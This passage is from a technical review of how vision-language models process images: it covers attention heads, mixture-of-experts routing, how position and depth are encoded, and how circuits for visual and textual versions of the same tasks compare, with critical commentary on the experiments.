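where $\hat y_c$ is the classifier's score for the function. Ma and colleagues found fewer important heads for the two spatial functions than for the others, and suggest that this scarcity helps explain why VLMs are poor at spatial reasoning. But the importance scores describe the classifier, not the VLM. If several heads carry the same information, the classifier can rely on one and ignore the rest.

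Masking the spatial perception heads lowered InternVL3 2B's score on spatial subquestions to 37.9%, compared with 61.4% when random heads were masked. The random control is doubtful because several of its scores match, to two decimal places, the paper's scores for the intact models. Either masking random heads changed nothing, or the two sets of figures are the same measurement. Ma and colleagues don't report whether masking the heads for one function affects performance on another.

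On VSR, a benchmark of true-or-false statements about photographs, masking the spatial heads lowered three models' accuracy from 62–66% to 18–24%. A model that had lost only its spatial information should still get about half right by guessing, so these scores suggest that the masked models often failed to give a valid answer.

Ma and colleagues strengthened the heads by shifting their activity in the direction that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers, but this raised scores on four outside benchmarks by at most 1.25 points, or two or three of the 200 questions in each. A method they call Spatial Head Activation did better, raising InternVL3 2B's score on spatial perception from 61.4% to 71.8%. However, it adds boxes and masks around the relevant objects in the picture, so the gain may come simply from marking where the objects are.

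### Finding heads by the words they promote

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) look for heads whose output lies along the directions of particular words, without using function labels. The method works much like TEXTSPAN, but its candidate directions are the rows of the language model's unembedding matrix, one for each word or word fragment. For a concept such as colour, they keep only the rows for colour words. They average a head's outputs over the image patches of each picture and run the algorithm, typically for 50 steps. The head's score is the share of the variance in its outputs that the chosen words explain.

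A single step applied to one example and the full vocabulary is equivalent to the logit lens. With many examples and several words, the method can rank whole heads.

The researchers then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs, or multiplied them by 5. They did the same to ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the top set, which is a better control than one that ignores layers. The table shows how reversing the outputs of 16 heads, about 1.6% of the total, affected LLaVA-NeXT 7B's captions. Values are relative to the intact model. CIDEr measures how well a caption agrees with captions written by people.

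| Concept | Concept words, selected heads | Concept words, random heads | CIDEr, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.18 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment | 0.10 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Quantity | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.83 |

"A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater", and two men holding a large cheque became one man. The captions remained fluent and mostly accurate, so broken output can't explain these changes. This is the clearest evidence that some heads in a VLM's backbone are separable from the rest, at least for describing pictures.

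Multiplying the same heads by 5 increased colour words by 39%, quantity words by 50% and sentiment words about fivefold. Some of the added words were wrong. The caption for a picture of two women walking dogs became "Three people walking two dogs", so amplifying the heads can increase the use of number words without improving the count.

The method selects heads that promote colour words, which may not be the heads that detect colour. A model could still represent the pink sweater but be less likely to mention its colour. Reversing the sign of a head's output is also a stronger change than removing the head, because a head that normally makes "pink" more likely then makes it less likely. The experiments therefore give clearer evidence of what the heads can control than of what the model needs them for.

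In classification, reversing the top 32 heads for handwritten digits cut LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on digits to 12% of its normal level, while reversing random heads left it at 99%. Reversing the digit heads also impaired recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numerals. Datasets of similar pictures shared more heads, and reversing the heads chosen for one reduced accuracy more on a similar dataset than on a dissimilar one. The heads seem to specialise in content, such as numerals, more than in particular benchmarks. But the contrast with random heads was weaker in other models. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, reversing 32 random heads cut accuracy on traffic signs to 38% of normal.

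### Experts that process mostly pictures

Some recent backbones have components that look much more like modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token:

$$y=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top-}k}g_e(x)\,E_e(x)$$

Here $E_e$ is an expert and $g_e$ is the weight the router gives it. Researchers can see which experts process image tokens just by recording the router's expert assignments.

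*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports such measurements for a model trained from scratch on pictures and text, with eight experts per layer. If $p_e$ is the share of image tokens among those sent to expert $e$, and $H$ is the binary entropy, the specialisation of a layer with $E$ experts is

$$S=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(1-H(p_e)\big)$$

An expert that receives equal shares of both kinds of token contributes 0, one with a 90/10 split contributes 0.53, and one that receives only one kind contributes 1. Specialisation was highest in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multimodal Generative Abilities* (2025) describes the same pattern in a model with 16 experts per layer. *MoTE* (2025) and *MoEMB* (2026) find that the choice of experts depends more on the type of input than on the task.

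Designers can also impose the split by giving each modality its own MLP. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, learned routing worked better than this, although the extra experts may account for part of the gain. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also finds that learned routing works better, both for predicting text and for generating images.

*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured specialisation in three large public models: Qwen3-VL 30B, Kimi-VL and Gemma 4 26B. Each uses only about 3 or 4 billion parameters per token. In Qwen3-VL, the experts formed two groups, one processing almost only image tokens and the other processing somewhat more text than images. Experts also specialised by subject matter. Related kinds of object, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, activated similar sets of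 experts even when they looked quite different.

### Removing the picture experts

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, tested whether the same three models need these experts. They called an expert "vision-exclusive" if it received an above-average share of image tokens and this share was more than ten times its share of text tokens. In Qwen3-VL, 727 of the 6,144 experts met this definition and together received a quarter of all image-token routing.

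The researchers blocked these experts so that the router sent tokens to other experts instead. They also silenced all routed experts at either image tokens or text tokens alone. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on five tests of visual perception.

| | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-exclusive experts removed | −0.8 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Same number of random experts removed | −2.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
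| All experts silenced at image tokens | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| All experts silenced at text tokens | −45 | −37 | −37 |

The vision-exclusive experts are therefore highly specialised, but the models can do without them. They were active, processing detailed parts of the picture and producing outputs of normal size. Ge and colleagues got much the same result in Qwen3-VL when they deleted the experts' outputs without letting other experts take over.

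Qwen3-VL depended much more on 424 experts that image tokens used heavily but text tokens also used. Removing them lowered accuracy by 31.5 points across eight visual tests. Removing them only at text tokens lowered it by 30 points, while removing them only at image tokens lowered it by one. Removing them at text tokens also lowered accuracy on a text-only science test by 22 points, so these experts aren't specific to vision.

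Reading text in pictures is an exception. When Ge and colleagues silenced all the experts at image tokens, accuracy on this task fell by 10 points in Qwen3-VL, 17 in Kimi-VL and 55 in Gemma 4. The experiments left the attention heads and the image encoder intact, so they don't show that the models can do without visual processing at image tokens.

Ge and colleagues trace much of the specialisation to load balancing, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally. Image tokens usually far outnumber text tokens, so spreading them over experts that text rarely uses evens out the load. Kimi-VL balances the load by adding a learned bias to each expert's routing score. Setting the biases to zero reduced the number of vision-exclusive experts from 144 to 53, with no clear change in accuracy. Balancing may not be the only cause, since *MoEMB* reports that experts split by modality during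 a training stage that had no balancing loss.

The routing pattern also does not explain why Gemma 4 depends so much on its experts at image tokens. Without its biases, Kimi-VL concentrates image tokens on a few experts about as strongly as Gemma 4 does, yet silencing all of them at those tokens lowers the score by only 3.8 points.

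## How vision-language models represent where things are

Suppose a picture shows a red, a green and a blue square in a row, and someone asks a VLM for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. The model could work out that the answer is the first square, then look up that square's colour. To do this, it needs a code for "first", "second" and "third" that stays the same whatever the squares look like. Earlier research found such content-independent codes in language models, which use them to track which attribute belongs to which thing in a text. Several open VLMs use similar codes for positions in a picture.

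### Position first, then colour

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for such a code in Qwen2-VL 7B, whose backbone has 28 layers. They showed the model several coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the remaining one. They compared the states of the caption's last token across many pictures. The states grouped by the remaining object's position in layers 19 and 20, and by its colour and shape in layers 23 to 27.

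To find the heads responsible, the researchers used pictures of two objects, A and B, and a caption that had so far described only A. They replaced a single head's output at the last token with that head's output from a run on a second picture. In one experiment, A and B were swapped in the second picture. A head that passes on the position of B, the object still to be described, should then direct the model to A's location and make A's colour more likely. The heads with this effect were mostly in layers 18 to 21. In another experiment, the second picture had a new object, C, in B's place. The heads that made C's colour more likely were mostly in layers 21 to 27, and they attended to the patches of the object that the model was about to describe.

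The best evidence that the code is independent of content comes from changing the keys of the image patches. (A head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can see.) The researchers averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many pictures:

$$D_{A\to B}=\mathbb{E}\,[k_B-k_A]$$

They added this difference to the keys of the object at position A and subtracted it from those of the object at position B. When asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model gave the colour of the shape at B in 93 to 99% of cases. The difference was an average over many pictures and contained little about any particular object, so the model must have been using a general code for position. The change worked best from layer 21 upwards and was much less effective in the earlier layers or in all layers at once, perhaps because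 it also disturbed the steps that find an object's position.

Assouel and colleagues also linked this position code to binding errors. On 4 × 4 grids, the model was right 79% of the time when the objects looked very different. When the objects shared colours and shapes, the code was weaker and accuracy was only 59%. The researchers then replaced the last token's state at layer 18 with an average state for the same target position, taken from the pictures with distinct objects, and accuracy rose from 59% to 70%. This patch supplies the right position, so the remaining errors probably arise when the model looks up the features.

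In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) separated position from colour in a single experiment. The original picture shows red, green and blue squares, and the right answer is "red". A second picture has different colours and its question is about the other side, so the right answer is "black", the colour of its third square. They copied the last token's state from the run on the second picture into the run on the original, one layer at a time.

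| Layer patched in Qwen2-VL 7B | Answer | What the patch transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue | The position, "third" |
| 23–27 | Black | The colour |

"Blue" is not the right answer in either run. The model gives this answer because the patch transfers the position "third", and the later layers then look up the third square in the original picture. The researchers found the same three phases in all five models they tested, including Gemma 3 4B and Pixtral 12B, though at different depths.

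### Position spreads over the background

To find where the last token gets its position code, Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained linear probes on the visual tokens entering the backbone to predict whether an object was on the left, in the middle or on the right. They used only tokens that showed an object, and the probes were almost always right on new pictures. When they applied the same probes to the background, the tokens above and below an object mostly received that object's label too, so the predictions formed vertical strips. When the objects were stacked, the strips were horizontal.

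One experiment tested whether the model uses this position information by replacing the visual tokens on the left and right with tokens from another picture, chosen so that each colour stayed where it was and only the position information changed. Replacing the tokens of the squares alone did not reliably change the answer. Replacing the tokens of both the squares and their strips made Qwen2-VL 7B choose the square on the wrong side. This happened when the replacement was made in the tokens that enter the backbone and in their states up to about layer 24.

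The two interventions differ greatly in size. Each square covers 4 of the 144 tokens in the 12 × 12 grid, while two strips four tokens wide would cover 96. The result therefore shows that information about position is spread widely across the tokens, but it doesn't show that the strips are a special structure.

The way image encoders mark position may explain the strips. Gemma's encoder adds a learned position embedding to every patch at the start, and patches in the same column share part of this embedding. A probe on the encoder's first layer already gave background tokens in an object's column a probability of 0.90 for the object's label, compared with 0.20 for tokens elsewhere. Qwen's encoder instead uses rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on a patch's row and column. In this encoder, the strips were absent at first and formed over the first five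 to ten layers.

A probe could therefore label the background correctly by reading the column, without any information about the objects. To separate an object's place in the frame from its rank among the objects, the researchers shifted the row of squares so that the third square in the left layout was in the same place as the first square in the right layout. A probe trained on both layouts could tell these two cases apart, so the encoder represents rank. A probe trained only on the left layout reached at most 10% accuracy on the right one in Gemma and 60% in Qwen2-VL, so the encoder also represents absolute place. Exchanging strips between the two layouts also made answers based on rank and answers based on place both fairly likely.

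### Mirroring only the position code

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, tested the image encoder's role in a different way. They left every pixel in place and mirrored only the column numbers that the encoder uses. In a grid $W$ patches wide, column $w$ becomes

$$w'=W-1-w$$

so a patch on the far left receives the position code of the far right. They then checked whether the model answered as it did when they really flipped the picture. The questions came from CV-Bench, a set of questions about photographs, and asked whether one object was to the left or right of another. The last two rows of the table include only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped picture.

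| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 4B | InternVL3 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as for the flipped picture, nothing mirrored | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Same answer as for the flipped picture, encoder's code mirrored | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% |
| Answers changed by mirroring the encoder's code | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Answers changed by mirroring the backbone's position numbers | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

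With only two possible answers, anything that confuses the model may also flip its answer, so the researchers scrambled the columns in other ways. Scrambles that kept the two objects in order flipped 19 to 50% of answers, depending on the model and the scramble, while those that reversed the order flipped 60 to 74%. Part of mirroring's effect is therefore disruption, but the order of the objects in the code also matters. On What'sUp, which has four options, mirroring changed nearly every answer about left and right, and 72 to 95% of answers moved to the opposite side.

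In the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, most of the effect came from the four layers in which every patch can attend to every other. Mirroring the code in only these four layers flipped as many answers as mirroring it everywhere, and mirroring it in only the last of the four flipped 72.5%. Mirroring it in the other 28 layers, where patches attend only within small windows, flipped 6.7%.

The backbone also gets position information from the position numbers it assigns to visual tokens and from the order of those tokens in the sequence. Mirroring the position numbers had little effect in either Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3. This test is weak in Qwen2.5-VL, because mirroring barely changes the angles that its backbone uses, but it is much stronger in InternVL3. Reversing the order of the tokens within each row changed fewer than 3% of left–right answers in all three model families.

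Removing the horizontal part of the encoder's code lowered accuracy on left and right to chance, about 50%, but changed accuracy on up and down by at most 5.6 points. Cui, Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment on computer-generated scenes that found a double dissociation between the two axes. This is one of the clearest cases of separability in a VLM, although the encoder's designers supply row and column separately, so training didn't have to discover the division.

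### A weaker backup in the backbone

To test whether the backbone can work out positions when the encoder doesn't supply them, Cui, Prakash and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that stood alone in the middle of a picture. They also replaced the background tokens with tokens from an empty picture. The squares kept their colours, but they all now had the position code of the centre.

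| Accuracy (chance is 33%) | Squares, intact | Squares, position removed | Everyday objects, position removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 100% | 60% | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 100% | 62% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 57% | 54% |
| Pixtral 12B | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Accuracy fell sharply in the Qwen and Gemma models but usually stayed above chance. Some of the drop may come from the artificial input, since no real picture contains three objects that are all in the centre.

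The researchers then exchanged only the squares' tokens again, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL 7B, the exchange now reversed the answer in layers 11 to 20, although it had been unreliable with the encoder's information intact. So the backbone had built its own position code on the object tokens, which it could do because the tokens still arrived in their usual order. This code represented an object's rank but very little of its absolute position. Cui, Yang and colleagues found a similar sign of a backup code. After they removed the encoder's horizontal code, mirroring the order and numbering of tokens in the backbone flipped about 30% of the answers that still followed the picture, but only 40 to 50 such questions remained per model.

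Pixtral does not fit well with the finding that the encoder supplies most position information. Exchanging strips had no effect in its first layers and worked only in layers 8 to 17, where its backbone also builds a code after the removal. Cui, Prakash and colleagues suggest that Pixtral relies mainly on the backbone's code, which may explain its poor accuracy on these simple pictures.

### Amplifying position directions in photographs

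The same team tested whether stronger position information would correct mistakes on ordinary photographs. The questions asked where one object in a COCO photograph was relative to another. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers took the directions $p_i$ that their probes had learned, such as "left" and "right", and added them to every visual token $v_t$:

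$$v_t\leftarrow v_t+\alpha_i\,p_i$$

The strength $\alpha_i$ ranged from 1 to 15. The main result uses the strength that worked best for each question. Choosing it requires knowing the right answer, so this result is an upper limit on what the method could achieve. Other tests used one strength for all questions, or one strength chosen on some failures and tested on the rest. The last two rows of the table combine the results for both axes.

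| Failures corrected | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2-VL 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Position directions, best strength per question | 40.2% | 54.5% |
| Random directions, best strength per question | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| Position directions, one strength | 26.8% | 42.6% |
| Random directions, one strength | 7.7% | 13.1% |
| Position directions, held-out failures | 24% (15 of 62) | 35% (18 of 52) |
| Random directions, held-out failures | 11% (7 of 62) | 17% (9 of 52) |

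The position directions outperformed random ones in every comparison, but the advantage on held-out failures is much smaller than the main result suggests. These figures also exclude questions the model had originally answered correctly. When the researchers retested all 440 questions at a strength of 6, accuracy rose from 60.0 to 70.9% in Qwen2-VL 2B, but only from 52.7 to 53.6% in Gemma, because the change also made 18.5% of Gemma's correct answers wrong.

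It is also unclear why the method works. The formula adds the same vectors to every token, so it doesn't increase the difference between a token on the left and one on the right. Directions learned from left and right corrected a third of the failures on above and below, almost as many as directions learned from those relations. Cui, Prakash and colleagues read this as a sign of a shared code for "first" and "second". But the same result would occur if the directions helped in a less specific way, such as making the model rely more on the picture. The method also corrected 12 of Pixtral's 44 failures, although Pixtral's backbone seemed to make little use of the encoder's position information.

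### Spatial IDs in the words of the question

The experiments so far located position on the visual tokens. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found it in the words of the question. They asked models questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" about a photograph and its mirror image. At one layer, they then replaced some of the states from the original run with those from the mirrored run. They tried this with all the image patches, with all the text tokens, and with only the words for the two objects. If $P$ is the probability of the right answer for the original picture, the effect of the swap is

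$$\text{belief shift}=\frac{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{swapped}}}{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the model answered as if it had seen the mirror image.

The effect of swapping the image patches was strong in the early layers and faded with depth. Swapping all the text tokens had more effect in the later layers. Swapping only "dog" and "cat" mattered in a narrow band of middle layers. By those layers, the tokens for the objects must have contained information about where the objects were, and a few layers later the model no longer depended on those tokens for it.

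As a control, the researchers changed the colours in the picture instead of mirroring it, and the belief shift varied widely. This result is little evidence either way, because changing the colours hardly affects the answer to a question about left and right, so the formula divides by a number close to zero.

To isolate the position information in an object's word, Kang and colleagues placed pictures of objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. Let $\phi_L(o;i,j)$ be the state of the word for object $o$ at layer $L$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$ of an $m\times m$ grid. They subtracted the word's average over all cells and then averaged the result over $N$ objects:

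$$\Delta_L(i,j)=\frac1N\sum_{o}\Big[\phi_L(o;i,j)-\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i',j'}\phi_L(o;i',j')\Big]$$

They call $\Delta_L(i,j)$ a spatial ID. For example, suppose there are only two cells, left and right, and a word's state has two coordinates.

| | Object on the left | Object on the right | Average | Spatial IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mug" | (5, 1) | (5, 3) | (5, 2) | (0, −1) and (0, 1) |
| "dog" | (2, 6) | (2, 8) | (2, 7) | (0, −1) and (0, 1) |

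The subtraction removes what is specific to mugs and dogs, leaving the same two IDs. Subtracting the left ID from the state of the word "mug" and adding the right ID changes that state from (5, 1) to (5, 3), as if the mug had moved. In the real models, the 16 IDs formed a rough grid in the middle layers.

The researchers steered 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters in this way, always choosing the IDs most likely to reverse the model's answer. In the median model, this flipped about 64% of answers about COCO photographs, while random vectors of the same length flipped 29.5%, so the IDs have a specific effect. However, each added vector was five times as long as the word's own state, which is far outside the normal range and probably explains why even random vectors flipped so many answers.

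In LLaVA, steering along the horizontal axis had no visible effect on answers about above and below, nor did steering along the vertical axis visibly affect answers about left and right. In some other models, the directions for the two axes were strongly correlated, so the axes may be harder to separate there. The words "left" and "right" in the question also carry spatial information. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, applying the IDs to those words flipped 48% of answers, compared with 81% for the objects' words.

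Position may also help a model bind colours to objects. Kang and colleagues used pairs of pictures in which two objects stayed in place but exchanged colours, and asked the model for the colour of one object. In their example, swapping the internal state of the object's word between the runs had no effect, but swapping the states of the colour words changed the answer. They suggest that each colour word's state encodes where that colour appears, and that the model matches this position to the one encoded in the object word's state. This is much like the lookup that Assouel and colleagues found, but the swaps alone don't show that the colour words' states encode position.

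### Two accounts or two stages?

Cui, Prakash and colleagues conclude that position information comes mainly from the encoder and lies on the visual tokens, with only a secondary code in the backbone. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model reasons with positions stored in the words of the question. These conclusions are compatible if the words get their positions from the visual tokens. Kang and colleagues sketch how this could happen. Suppose each visual token is the sum of its content $s_p$ and a linear function of its position code $\psi(p)$, and the word "dog" attends almost entirely to the patch showing the dog. The head then copies both parts into the word. Subtracting the average over positions removes the content, which leaves

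$$\Delta_L(i,j)\approx M\Big(\psi(i,j)-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{p}\psi(p)\Big)$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix. On this account, the spatial IDs are a transformed copy of the encoder's own position codes. In three models, a simple linear map from position codes to IDs did explain 85 to 90% of the variance. But the researchers measured this on the same data that they used to fit the map, and almost any two sets of vectors that form a smooth grid would be closely related.

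Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested the connection directly in versions of LLaVA, InternVL and Pixtral. They used pairs of simple scenes that differed in which of two objects was in which place. Patching the visual tokens affected the answer most in the early and middle layers, patching the words for the objects did so in the middle layers, and patching the last token did so in the late layers. They then patched the visual tokens from one scene into the model's run on the other and measured the position information in the question's words in later layers. Both this information and the answer shifted towards the scene the tokens came from, and the answer flipped in 51 to 69% of cases. These figures are averages over all layers, including late ones where the visual tokens no longer matter.

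This supports the idea that position passes from the visual tokens to the objects' words and then to the last token. It doesn't prove that the answer depends on the words, because the last token could also get position directly from the visual tokens. The patching experiment by Salazar and colleagues gives partial evidence that it does, since Qwen3-VL's answers about relations nearly always followed the question's tokens.

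Much of the remaining difference comes from the questions the studies asked. Kang and colleagues asked the model for the spatial relation between two objects, so once the word tokens encode both positions, the model can answer without the image. Cui, Prakash and colleagues gave the relation and asked for a colour, so the last token still had to retrieve the colour from the right place in the image. Swapping visual tokens at layers up to 24 could therefore still change the answer.

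Song and colleagues' results also support the claim that information about position spreads beyond the objects, and suggest that it spreads beyond the strips too. Patching the objects and their strips flipped only 34% of answers in LLaVA, 12% in InternVL and 5% in Pixtral, far fewer than patching all the visual tokens did.

To answer correctly, the model must represent both objects' positions and also which object the question is about and which is the reference, since "Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is the plate left of the cup?" have opposite answers. On What'sUp, LLaVA-1.6 answered 89% of single questions correctly, but only 81% of pairs in which the two objects swapped roles. Song and colleagues found a separate direction for these roles in the representations of the question's words. Disrupting it made role-dependent answers worse, and steering along it improved accuracy and consistency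 on photographs in most settings. Cui, Yang and colleagues similarly report that in most of the remaining errors, the model gives the same relation whichever object the question is about.

### Finding where a mistake arises

If an answer depends on this chain, spatial IDs can help locate the step that failed. Kang and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5 7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. When these models answered wrongly, the IDs in the objects' words tended to be wrong too, so the mistakes probably happened before the models compared the positions.

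The researchers also blurred either the object or another part of the picture. Blurring other regions affected LLaVA's answers more on questions it got wrong than on those it got right, which suggests that its encoder had not identified the object properly. Llama showed no such difference, so its mistakes may arise when position information moves from the visual tokens to the words. When the researchers inserted the correct IDs in test pictures, LLaVA's accuracy rose by 13.4% at layer 1, while Llama's rose by about 1%, and only in the middle layers, although Llama had fewer mistakes to correct.

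IDs can also serve as a training signal. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL 2B on synthetic pictures with an extra penalty for IDs that didn't match the true positions. After 3,200 steps, the model correctly answered 91% of questions about COCO photographs, compared with 85% after the same training without the penalty.

### Depth

An image encoder's position code records row and column but not distance from the camera, so a VLM has to infer depth from other cues, such as height in the picture. On a floor or a street, things further away usually appear higher up. Cui, Yang and colleagues tested whether models get this cue from the encoder's row numbers, using CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, mirroring the encoder's row numbers without changing the pixels changed 43.9% of the answers. Mirroring its column numbers changed 19.7%, and mirroring the backbone's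 row numbers changed 6.1%.

Mirroring the rows changed 51% of the answers that had followed the cue, but only 17% of those that had gone against it. Randomly scrambling the rows had a similar but weaker effect, so the model's use of the cue depends on an intact code for height, but mirroring doesn't specifically reverse it. The pattern did not recur on another benchmark, EmbSpatial.

An object's height in the picture is often a good cue to its distance. In the CV-Bench questions, the higher object was farther away 84.9% of the time, and the model followed the cue equally often. The cue misleads when the nearer object is higher in the picture, such as a lamp that hangs close to the camera above a distant chair. Cui, Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the objects' visual tokens can still contain the correct depth order when the model's answer follows a misleading cue. Strengthening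 that information in the tokens shifted the answers. At least some depth errors therefore come from how the model uses depth information, not from a lack of it.

Kang and colleagues found that height and depth share a direction in LLaVA-1.5 7B, but their results conflict on whether higher goes with nearer or farther. Steering the representation of an object's word upwards made both "above" and "front" more likely. But when they compared the spatial words themselves, "above" lay close to "behind" and "below" close to "front", which fits the visual cue that objects higher in an image tend to be farther away. The model evidently doesn't represent height and depth separately, which may be why it has trouble with depth.

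Amplifying position directions also worked for depth. Using directions learned from objects in front of and behind a reference object, Cui, Prakash and colleagues corrected 14 of 20 held-out failures in Qwen2-VL 2B, compared with 6 for random directions. The patching experiments traced how models represent left and right, but nobody has yet done the same for depth.

Questions about the shape of a 3D object are harder still, because the model has to combine several views. Given two views of an object built from coloured blocks, current VLMs almost never count the blocks of every colour correctly, though most people can. For one model with 27 billion parameters, a probe could recover all the counts for most objects from the visual tokens that enter the backbone. As with the misleading depth cue, the backbone fails to use much of the information it receives.

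## The same task asked in pictures and in words

VLMs often do better on a task when the information is given in words rather than in a picture. For example, Gemma 3 12B correctly names the colour of the third object from the left 76% of the time when given a description of the scene, but only 46% of the time when given an image of it. The same backbone processes both versions, so comparing the circuits used for each may show at which step the picture version goes wrong.

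Nikankin and colleagues made this comparison for five tasks, each in a visual and a textual form:

- Counting: how many objects of one kind appear in a list of seven words, or in a picture of seven objects.
- Arithmetic: the result of a calculation such as 56 + 14, typed in the prompt or printed on a white image.
- Spatial ordering: the colour of an object at a given place in a row of four.
- Factual recall: an athlete's sport, a musician's instrument or a landmark's country, given the name or a photograph.
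- Sentiment: whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral, given a short description or a generated picture of it.

| Accuracy, text / picture | Counting | Arithmetic | Spatial ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 79.3% / 70.9% | 99.2% / 67.6% | 86.8% / 74.2% | 73.5% / 68.1% | 97.4% / 92.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | 49.3% / 66.1% | 25.7% / 22.7% | 77.4% / 80.6% | 83.4% / 45.0% | 98.3% / 69.7% |
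| Gemma 3 12B | 89.3% / 73.4% | 99.0% / 87.5% | 76.1% / 46.0% | 80.7% / 66.5% | 98.7% / 92.6% |

Performance was better with text in 13 of the 15 cases. The two forms aren't equally hard, though, because the objects in a list are already separated and named, while the model has to recognise the objects in a picture first.

### Attribution patching and faithfulness

To find a circuit, Nikankin and colleagues paired each prompt $p$, whose right answer is $r$, with a random prompt $p'$ for the same task with a different answer $r'$. They measured the logit difference $\mathrm{LD}$, the model's raw score for $r$ minus its raw score for $r'$. Copying a component's activation from the run on $p'$ into the run on $p$ would show how much $\mathrm{LD}$ depends on that component, but there are too many heads, neurons and token positions to test them one at a time.

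Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients. The version that Nikankin and colleagues used, with integrated gradients, gives component $u$ the score

$$E(u)=\left|\,(a_{u,p'}-a_{u,p})\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}(e_i)}{\partial a_u}\right|,\qquad e_i=e'+\frac ik(e-e')$$

Here $a_{u,p}$ is the component's activation on prompt $p$, and $e$ and $e'$ are the input embeddings of the two prompts. The gradient is the rate at which $\mathrm{LD}$ changes with the activation. The rate at any single point can be misleading, so the method averages it over $k=5$ inputs on the way from $p'$ to $p$. If an activation is 0.2 on one prompt and 0.7 on the other, and the average gradient is −3, the estimated effect of the swap is −1.5 and the score is 1.5.

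The researchers averaged the scores over many prompts and put the highest-scoring components in the circuit. They then tested it on other prompts by giving every component outside the circuit its activation from $p'$. If $\mathrm{LD}_c$ is the logit difference that remains, $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}}$ is that of the intact model, and $\mathrm{LD}_{\varnothing}$ is the value when every component has its activation from $p'$, the faithfulness of circuit $c$ on a set of prompts $T$ is

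$$F(c,T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{p\in T}\frac{\mathrm{LD}_c-\mathrm{LD}_{\varnothing}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\varnothing}}$$

Suppose the intact model scores the right answer 5 higher than the wrong one, and the model with everything replaced scores it 3 lower. A circuit that scores the right answer 3.4 higher has a faithfulness of (3.4 + 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.8. For each model, task and form, Nikankin and colleagues kept the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness above 0.8.

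The visual circuits were usually two to four times as large as the textual ones, partly because a picture occupies more token positions. Seven of the 15 visual circuits needed 20% of the model's components, a large share given that a circuit is supposed to be a small part of the network.

### How much the circuits overlap

Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit into three parts by token position. The data part covers the picture or the text that replaces it, the query part covers the question, and the generation part covers the last token, where the answer appears. They measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Larger circuits share more components by chance, so they also computed the IoU for random circuits of the same sizes and rescaled:

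$$\mathrm{NIoU}=\frac{\mathrm{IoU}-\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1-\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 components, the textual circuit has 70, the visual circuit has 150, and they share 40. The union is 180, so the IoU is 40/180, or 0.22. Two random circuits of these sizes would share an average of 10.5 components, for an IoU of about 0.05. The corrected overlap is (0.22 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.18.

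The researchers report the same figure, 18%, as the average overlap for the real circuits. The overlap was close to zero in the data part, 12% in the query part and 38% in the generation part. For the data part, they ignored token positions and compared only which heads and neurons each circuit used, because no word in a list corresponds to a particular patch. The 12% is the most surprising figure, because the query part processes almost the same words in both forms of the task.

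Two searches for the same task in the same form may find different circuits, and a random baseline doesn't show how much those circuits would overlap. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search in vision transformers, two circuits for the same category typically shared 60 to 80% of their edges. If repeated searches in VLMs give similar results, noise from the search explains some of the difference between textual and visual circuits, but their 12% overlap is too low for noise to explain most of it.

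### Swapping parts between circuits

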